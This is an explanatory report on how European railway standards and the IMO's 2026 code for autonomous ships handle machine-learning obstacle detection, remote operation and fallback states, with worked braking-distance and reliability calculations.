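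A train needs far more room to stop than a car does. At 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, and with a deceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared, the braking distance is

27.8² / (2 × 0.8) ≈ 480 metres.

If the system takes two seconds to recognise the person and build up brake pressure, the train needs another 56 metres to stop. In a 4,000-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 30-degree field of view, a person half a metre wide and 480 metres away is only about eight pixels wide.

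The system must also work out which track the person is on. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) identifies this problem as a difference from cars. Neighbouring tracks are about four metres apart, so at 480 metres an error of half a degree is enough to place someone on the wrong track.

On curves, the required detection range may be impossible to achieve. If bushes stand five metres from the centre of a track with a 500-metre radius, the view along the track ends after about 140 metres. A train travelling at 100 km/h that starts braking when a person comes into view at that distance hits them at about 84 km/h, whether a driver or a neural network is watching. Railways accept this limit for human drivers and rely on fences, warnings and the law to keep people off the track.

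### How European railways judge safety

Three standards cover most of the work. EN 50126 sets out the process from the first hazard analysis to the end of a system's life, EN 50129 covers the safety case for electronic signalling, and EN 50716, which replaced the better-known EN 50128 in 2023, covers software.

Engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) according to how often it may fail dangerously. The last column is for a function that runs continuously.

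| Level | Tolerable failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

Engineers can calculate such rates for random hardware faults. For software, the level instead determines which development methods the team should use. Functions less critical than SIL 1 need only "basic integrity". An assessor must examine software at SIL 1 or above. LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, says that the supplier or the customer may appoint the assessor, who must be independent of the project team.

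EU law adds a common safety method for changes to the railway. The company proposing a change first decides whether the change is significant, considering how novel and complex it is and what could happen if it failed. For a significant change, the company must show that each risk is acceptable by following recognised standards, by comparing the new system with a similar one already in use, or by estimating the risk directly. An independent body then assesses this work. Using a neural network instead of a driver to watch the track is a significant change, and no recognised standard covers it, so the company must rely on comparison with a similar system or a direct estimate of the risk.

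### Machine learning is "not recommended"

EN 50716 (*Railway Applications*, 2023), a standard from CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards, includes a table of techniques for software architecture. The table marks artificial intelligence and machine learning "NR", defined as "positively Not Recommended", at all four integrity levels. At basic integrity, it makes no recommendation for or against them.

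Developers may still use the technique despite the mark if they record their reasons. But Röhrig (2025), in *sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, a report by the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, warns that justifying this choice would not be enough, because a learned component would also fail many of the standard's other requirements for activities and documents. Developers can borrow methods from elsewhere, such as ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, but must prove in each case that these are as effective as the integrity level requires.

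CENELEC gives four reasons for caution. Training data is incomplete, and nobody can measure how much the tests cover. Training only approximates the intended function, so somebody has to check that the network learned the right one. Finally, tiny changes to an image can completely change the result, partly because the network relies on correlations instead of causes.

The mark is unlikely to disappear soon. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment, adds guidance on AI but no new technical requirements. CENELEC lists 25 April 2027 as the amendment's publication date. The EU AI Act does not supply such requirements either, because it leaves trains to railway law.

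### The safe.trAIn project

From January 2022 to March 2025, a German consortium led by Siemens studied how to prove that a driverless regional train can detect obstacles safely. Its project, safe.trAIn, covered detecting people on the track and detecting objects, such as trees, cars and landslides, that could injure passengers in a collision. *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025) presents protecting passengers as an existing duty under German operating rules, and protecting people on the track as "probably needed for public acceptance".

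The detection system combines several methods:

- Two detectors, one learned and one hand-written, look for objects in laser-scanner data.
- A learned detector looks for people and large objects in camera images.
- A learned track detector marks which parts of the camera image are track.
- Satellite positioning and a digital map show where the train is and where the track should be.

Other software combines the results and decides whether an object is in the train's path, while monitors check the components and the system as a whole. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* presents a design for freight trains that relies on redundant detectors failing independently, but fog can affect a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

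The consortium used the comparison method, with the human driver as the existing system. It drew on an earlier German study and further analysis to derive a target of missing at most 1% of obstacles. A limit per obstacle makes sense because regional trains seldom meet any, but it is hard to convert into an hourly rate. If a train meets a person on its track once in 10,000 operating hours, a 1% miss rate means one missed person per million hours, which is at the strict end of SIL 1. On a line where people trespass ten times as often, the same detector would miss ten times as many people per hour.

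A tester needs about 300 separate encounters without a miss to show, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1%. Real encounters are too rare and dangerous to collect on purpose, so the project tested mainly in simulation.

Zeller describes five pillars of the safety argument: a sound development process, varied and redundant detectors, some understanding of why the networks produce their results, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring in service. The consortium compiled a list of 22 weaknesses typical of AI, such as inaccurate labels or poor performance in rare cases. Engineers turn each weakness into goals for the particular train, then into requirements they can check, and then collect evidence. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies this method to the track detector. For inaccurate labels, a requirement might limit the share of track pixels that annotators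 mark wrongly. Zeller and Schnitzer concede that experts must often choose such thresholds by judgement, because it may be unclear how a given weakness affects the whole train's safety.

One test found that a network had learned the concepts of a person on the rails and a vehicle on the rails, but the two concepts had identical scores. Zeller infers from this that the network was responding to a context they share. That may be good enough for braking, but it is a reason to test the network on people in unusual surroundings.

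A monitor for unfamiliar objects correctly flagged a shopping trolley and a signal box, but it also flagged people when important features were hidden. SMIRK, the car braking system, rejected a real pedestrian because the person looked unfamiliar. A train could instead brake for any unfamiliar object on its track, though this would cause more false alarms.

**What remained unproven.** Zeller and Schnitzer name four weaknesses that the project could not show to be under control:

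- Nobody could demonstrate that results from simulated images carry over to real ones.
- The project lacked sufficient methods for finding rare cases and proving that the detector handles them.
- It did not address how to measure the networks' uncertainty.
- It did not apply existing methods for noticing when conditions on the line drift away from the training data.

The gap between simulation and reality is the most serious concern, because so much of the testing took place in simulation. Zeller and Schnitzer report no measured miss rate to compare with the 1% target. They dismiss a fifth concern, that the obstacles might change, because humans will not evolve during a train's lifetime. However, people's clothing and what they ride will change in that time.

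The consortium intended to produce only a sample safety case, and late test data delayed it. Röhrig, whose company assessed the sample, knows of no detection system that fully takes over the driver's task. The project led to two published specifications, which the German engineering association VDE lists as DIN DKE SPEC 99002, on terminology, and 99004, on the operational design domain (ODD).

### Trials on real trains

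A later German project, AutomatedTrain, put the equipment on a real train, a Siemens Mireo. After receiving a command to start, the train tested its own systems and travelled without a driver from the depot to its first station, reacting to obstacles on the way. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* reports that the trip proved the technology feasible on an open network.

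The task was much easier than running a regional service. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, Germany's rail digitalisation programme, limited the task to trips without passengers at no more than 40 km/h, on track where the European signalling system ETCS already keeps trains apart. The partners chose Siemens's own test centre for the demonstration. From 40 km/h the train stops in about 77 metres, less than a sixth of the distance it needs from 100 km/h, so the trial provides little evidence that the system can detect obstacles at long range.

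Siemens has also installed an obstacle detector on Berlin S-Bahn trains in daily service. According to Urban Transport Magazine, the detector records data in the background and does not affect the driving. Siemens can therefore expose it to rain, low sun and dirty lenses without risk to anyone. The recordings will contain many false alarms to study but few cases in which the detector misses a person, because people are rarely on the track.

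### What control-centre staff can do

In a driverless metro, control-centre staff see the trains' positions, fault messages and onboard camera images, and can talk to passengers over an intercom. They can order an emergency stop, hold other trains, cut traction power or restart a train after a fault.

The emergency stop is useful when a passenger reports a fire or someone sees trespassers ahead, but it cannot replace the obstacle detector. If a person on the track comes into view 480 metres ahead and staff take five seconds to notice and react, a train at 100 km/h covers 139 metres in that time and then hits the person at about 54 km/h.

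Remote driving is more practical because staff can keep the speed low. At 25 km/h, a train covers about 12 metres during a 1.5-second reaction time and a 0.3-second link delay, then another 30 metres while braking, so the remote driver needs a clear view of little more than 40 metres. A German project called RemODtrAIn is developing remote driving over 5G for depots, supported by learned obstacle detection. Railways Africa's *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations* (2025) lists an ICE 4 high-speed train in Cologne among the project's test vehicles.

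If the link or the brakes fail, somebody has to go to the train. Metro staff may arrive from the next station within minutes, but reaching a train on a rural line could take an hour. An attendant on board, as at GoA3, avoids that wait.

### When stopping is dangerous

Trains normally stop when something goes wrong, which is right for most faults but can kill people in a tunnel fire. In February 2003, an arsonist set fire to a metro train in a station in Daegu, South Korea. Controllers let a second train enter the station, where it stopped beside the burning one and lost power before it could leave. The fire killed 192 people, most of them from the second train.

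Both trains had drivers, but the case matters for unattended trains because stopping was the wrong response and the control centre did not prevent it. A train 1.5 kilometres from the next station reaches it in 90 seconds at 60 km/h, while passengers walking through smoke at one metre per second need 25 minutes. European rules require passenger trains for long tunnels to be able to run for 15 minutes at 80 km/h with a fire on board, enough to cover 20 kilometres. If a passenger pulls the emergency brake, the driver can override it until the train is out of the tunnel. On a train without a driver, either the software or the control centre must override the brake.

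A learned obstacle detector may mistake smoke drifting ahead of the train for an object on the track, and a train that always brakes for unknown objects would then stop in the tunnel. The control centre could authorise it to continue slowly, but staff seeing the same smoky image may not be able to rule out a person. Engineers therefore have to decide before the train enters service whether the risk of stopping in smoke or the risk of hitting someone takes priority in each part of the line.

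### Signalling and dispatching

The interlocking usually needs SIL 4, so machine learning is "not recommended" there. Learned tools face fewer restrictions in dispatching, where staff decide which train goes first after a delay. If a tool proposes a route that another train occupies, the interlocking blocks it, so an ordinary mistake only delays trains. Such a tool may need only basic integrity. According to CENELEC (2026), the amendment should state expressly that AI has potential in areas that are not critical to safety. It should also explain that the "not recommended" mark does not strictly apply to support tools, such as those programmers use to write or test code.

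Research on reading signals is closer to the critical functions. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) tests a network that recognises signals from camera images while a train moves around a yard. A separate checker accepts or rejects each detection, and a mathematical model of the train and track allows for missed signals and false detections. Developers therefore don't have to trust the network as much, but a checker that only examines detections cannot recover a missed signal.

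Dispatching software can also cause harm when staff bypass the interlocking. At Bad Aibling in Germany in 2016, a dispatcher who had been playing a game on his phone used a special signal that let a train proceed despite the interlocking. Two trains collided head-on and 12 people died. A learned tool that advised dispatchers on such an override would need more than basic integrity, because its advice would affect safety and the interlocking would not stop a mistake.

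## The international code for autonomous ships

Ships rely largely on their crews to notice other ships and give way. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first global rules for cargo ships on which software or remote staff do some or all of that work. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* took effect on 1 July 2026, but governments do not have to apply it.

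### The timetable for a mandatory code

A binding version of the code is several years away. In 2022, IMO planned a voluntary code for 2024 and a mandatory one in force by 2028 (Cain and Orford, *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code*, 2022). It now plans to start work on the mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 (Cyprus Mail, *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code*, 2026). Several delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 (IMO, *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, 2026).

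Until then, governments and companies are to report their experience with the voluntary code. The committee ran out of time to discuss how they should report it and postponed the discussion until its December 2026 session.

The Code covers cargo ships under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. It excludes passenger ships and high-speed cargo craft. A ship with a full crew can still fall under the Code if, for example, software takes over the look-out.

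### How a flag state approves a ship

The Code's technical chapters set goals instead of fixed limits. The goal for navigation is that it be safe. The requirements under that goal include maintaining adequate situational awareness, and the expected performances include continuously monitoring all the information the system needs. IMO gives no detection range or permitted miss rate. The overall standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship.

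Suppose a company wants to run a 100-metre container ship between two ports with nobody aboard at sea. It needs approval from the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, and the work has five main parts:

1. The company writes a concept of operations, which states what people and software do in each part of the voyage. A crew might take the ship out of harbour and then leave it to software and a remote operator.
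2. It defines an operational envelope for the whole ship, such as the highest waves and densest traffic the ship can handle. Each system also has its own operational design domain (ODD). If fog takes the cameras outside their domain, the ship may continue as long as its other equipment keeps it within the envelope.
3. It assesses the risks, including events that impair several systems at once.
4. It plans at least one fallback state, which the ship enters when it cannot stay within its envelope.
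5. It tests the ship against criteria agreed with the flag state. Simulation can support full-scale tests but should not replace them.

The flag state, or an organisation acting for it, then certifies the ship. The remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates.

This method suits ships, which differ more from one another than cars of the same type do. But as with car approvals, authorities may disagree about the same evidence, and IMO records the view that many developing countries lack the technical expertise to oversee such ships. Under the Code, a ship's certificate lapses if the owner moves the ship to another flag, and the new flag state must satisfy itself that the ship complies. The mutual recognition of car approvals lacks this safeguard.

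### What the Code requires of learned components

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) presents the Code as support for "AI-enabled" ships, but the Code mentions neither AI nor machine learning. It has eight principles for all software, including reliability, robustness, human control and the prevention of unintended bias.

The provision that software should be explainable "for all decision-making processes" is the hardest to apply to a neural network. Read strictly, it would require a reason for every boat the network detects or misses. The rest of that paragraph of the code suggests a milder reading, which would require the relevant staff to understand the technology and be able to audit its data sources and design. A company could meet that by documenting which images it used and how it tested the network.

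The Code also calls for testing throughout the software's life. An update that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of a software system can lead to an additional survey, and retraining a look-out network could easily count as such an update. Logs must be detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions, but the minimum storage period is only 30 days. The EU AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems, though it reaches marine equipment only through sector law.

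Classification societies give more specific guidance. They are private organisations that write technical rules for ships and often inspect ships for flag states. Their international association helped draft the Code and supplied definitions and technical input, according to IACS (2026). In 2023, the Norwegian society DNV published DNV-RP-0671, a recommended practice for AI-enabled systems. The document uses the same basic form as a safety case.

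For the container ship, an assessor could ask for evidence that the training images include small wooden boats, that the test images come from different voyages than the training images, and that the network still works with salt on the camera lens. DNV's practice applies to many industries, so the developer has to decide how many missed boats are acceptable.

### The master ashore

Kei (2026), a vice president of the American classification society ABS, writes in *MASS Momentum* that attention has shifted from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. The Code reflects this approach by requiring every ship to have a human master who is responsible for it at all times and has the means to intervene.

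The master may work from the remote operations centre if nobody is aboard, but should be on the ship if "crew or persons" are aboard. Read literally, this rule causes a problem when an empty ship rescues people from the water, because they become persons on board while the master may be hundreds of kilometres away. The drafters probably did not expect the master to come out to the ship, since the Code elsewhere provides for rescued people to communicate with the remote centre.

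A ship may have several masters during a voyage but only one at a time. The new master must have enough time to understand the situation before taking over, but the Code doesn't set a minimum time.

IMO does not say whether one person may be master of several ships at once. A remote centre may operate several ships, but it needs a separate staffing document for each and a joint watchkeeping plan that every flag state concerned has approved. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a review of the assumptions behind the approval. For now, the committee has also decided not to include separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks.

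A master responsible for several ships may face more than one emergency at once. When an emergency alarm sounds, the master and dedicated operators should be able to take control until the emergency is over. If four ships under one master each have a five-hour emergency once every 1,000 hours on average, and these occur independently, about 3% of emergencies overlap with one on another ship. A storm or a satellite failure could affect all four at once, just as the San Francisco power cut affected many of Waymo's cars. A flag state that allows one master for several ships should therefore ask who would take command of the second ship if two had emergencies at the same time.

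### What the remote centre must be able to do

Remote operators need at least the qualifications that the international convention on seafarers' training requires for their duties, plus training in remote operation. Germany, by contrast, requires remote supervisors of cars to have an engineering qualification. The flag state may treat the remote centre as part of the ship's bridge for watchkeeping. One delegation objected that nobody yet has enough experience of remote centres to decide this.

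Operators must be able to keep a watch, exchange timely information with the ship and with others nearby, and see whether the connection is working. They must also know which systems they can control and from where. The ship must never be controlled from two places at once.

The override must be simple, take effect immediately and be independent of the system it controls. Operators should have "ample time" to understand the situation before they take over. Giving them this time is easier on the open sea than on a road, but a master alerted two minutes before a collision may have too little time to work out which of five nearby vessels is the danger.

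### When the link fails

The communication link should keep its full capacity after any single failure. If it drops or becomes too slow, the ship must have a planned response, which may include a fallback state but does not always require the ship to stop. After a security incident, however, a ship that loses communication should enter a fallback state and stay in it until the link is secure again.

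The company and the flag state choose the fallback states. For the container ship, they might consider these:

| Fallback | When it helps | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | The water is shallow and the ship is clear of traffic. | The ship is in a busy channel or above a cable. |
| Hold position with the engines | The wind is light and the ship has enough fuel. | The failure has also affected the engines or satellite positioning. |
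| Continue slowly to a waiting area | The look-out system still works. | Fog has blinded the cameras. |
| Drift | There is plenty of open water. | Land or other ships are close. |

The IMO expects a fallback state to avoid harm to people, other ships and the environment. No single fallback state is safe everywhere, so more than one independent one should be available at any time, depending on the risk assessment. For example, if a ship loses its communications link and drifts at 1.5 knots towards a reef six nautical miles away, staff have four hours to restore the link or get a tug to the ship.

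### A look-out "by sight and hearing"

Ships under the Code must also comply with the binding international collision regulations of 1972. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times "by sight and hearing" and by all other available means. Other rules refer to good seamanship and the ordinary practice of seamen.

On the container ship, a neural network classifies objects in the camera images, radar measures their distance, and a watchkeeper ashore sees the results. A 15-metre wooden fishing boat is ahead in fog, sounding its horn.

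Supporters of this arrangement can point out that Rule 5 places the duty on the vessel without specifying where the person looking must be, and that the Code expressly allows a watch from ashore. Ships with enclosed bridges already use microphones and loudspeakers to relay sound signals from outside. Cameras can cover every direction without fatigue, and infrared ones work in the dark. The watchkeeper can supply what the network lacks by listening to the relayed sound, answering radio calls and judging what the other crew is likely to do.

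One argument against the Code is that it does not specifically require autonomous navigation systems to evaluate sound signals or radio hails. Most cannot yet do so, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026). Sound signals matter most in fog, when cameras are least useful. When a fog signal is heard ahead, a ship must generally slow to the minimum speed at which it can steer. If neither the software nor the watchkeeper detects the signal, the ship may not slow down.

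Hearing has limits for human crews too. The horn of a boat this size typically carries about half a nautical mile, or 926 metres, and the boat may sound it only every two minutes. If the ship travels at 12 knots and the boat approaches at 5, the distance between them shrinks by about 1,050 metres between blasts. Even a perfect listener might hear nothing before the collision, so the ship also needs radar and a lower speed. This weakens the claim that a human ear on the bridge would solve the problem, but the ship must still listen for signals.

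The reliability of the look-out by sight depends on whether the watchkeeper scans the raw images or only responds to alerts. Suppose the network misses one small boat in 200. If the watchkeeper looks at the screen only after an alert, the two together still miss one in 200. If the watchkeeper also scans the raw images and alone would miss one boat in 20, the combined rate could fall to one in 4,000, provided the misses are independent. A watchkeeper responsible for several ships will have little time to scan images, so the look-out by sight will depend mostly on the network.

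Good seamanship is even harder to delegate. An experienced officer may slow down because a group of dinghies looks like a sailing class, although no rule mentions sailing classes. Engineers cannot fully specify this judgement, just as they cannot fully specify how to recognise a pedestrian. The watchkeeper can make it, but only if they understand the situation clearly and have enough time.

In early 2022, the Japanese container ship Suzaku sailed about 790 kilometres from Tokyo Bay to Ise Bay and back in a trial of the technology. Its sensors included cameras with learned object recognition, and staff monitored it from a centre ashore. Orca AI, which supplied the camera system, reported that the ship operated autonomously for about 99% of the voyage and made 107 avoidance manoeuvres without human intervention. Even if all 107 were correct, we can be only 95% confident that the failure rate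 for such manoeuvres is below about 3%. The count also leaves out any boat the system never detected, and it does not show whether the system could interpret a horn. A crew was aboard throughout, so the trial did not establish that a remote look-out satisfies Rule 5.

IMO notes that Japan has since moved to a second stage with four ships and two remote centres. The most useful results for the legal question would be how often the people aboard saw or heard something that the system and the staff ashore had missed.

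In clear weather, a watchkeeper who gives one ship full attention, with live images and sound, has a good argument that they meet Rule 5. The argument is weak for someone who waits for alerts from several ships. It fails when the link drops, because the ship loses the human who was listening and judging, but the duty to keep a look-out continues. A ship that keeps moving in its fallback state therefore needs a look-out system that works without human help, including in fog.

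A voluntary code cannot relax a binding treaty, so a flag state's certificate does not settle whether a ship's look-out was proper. A court may have to decide that after a collision. A coastal state may object before any collision occurs. During the IMO debate, one government reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters.
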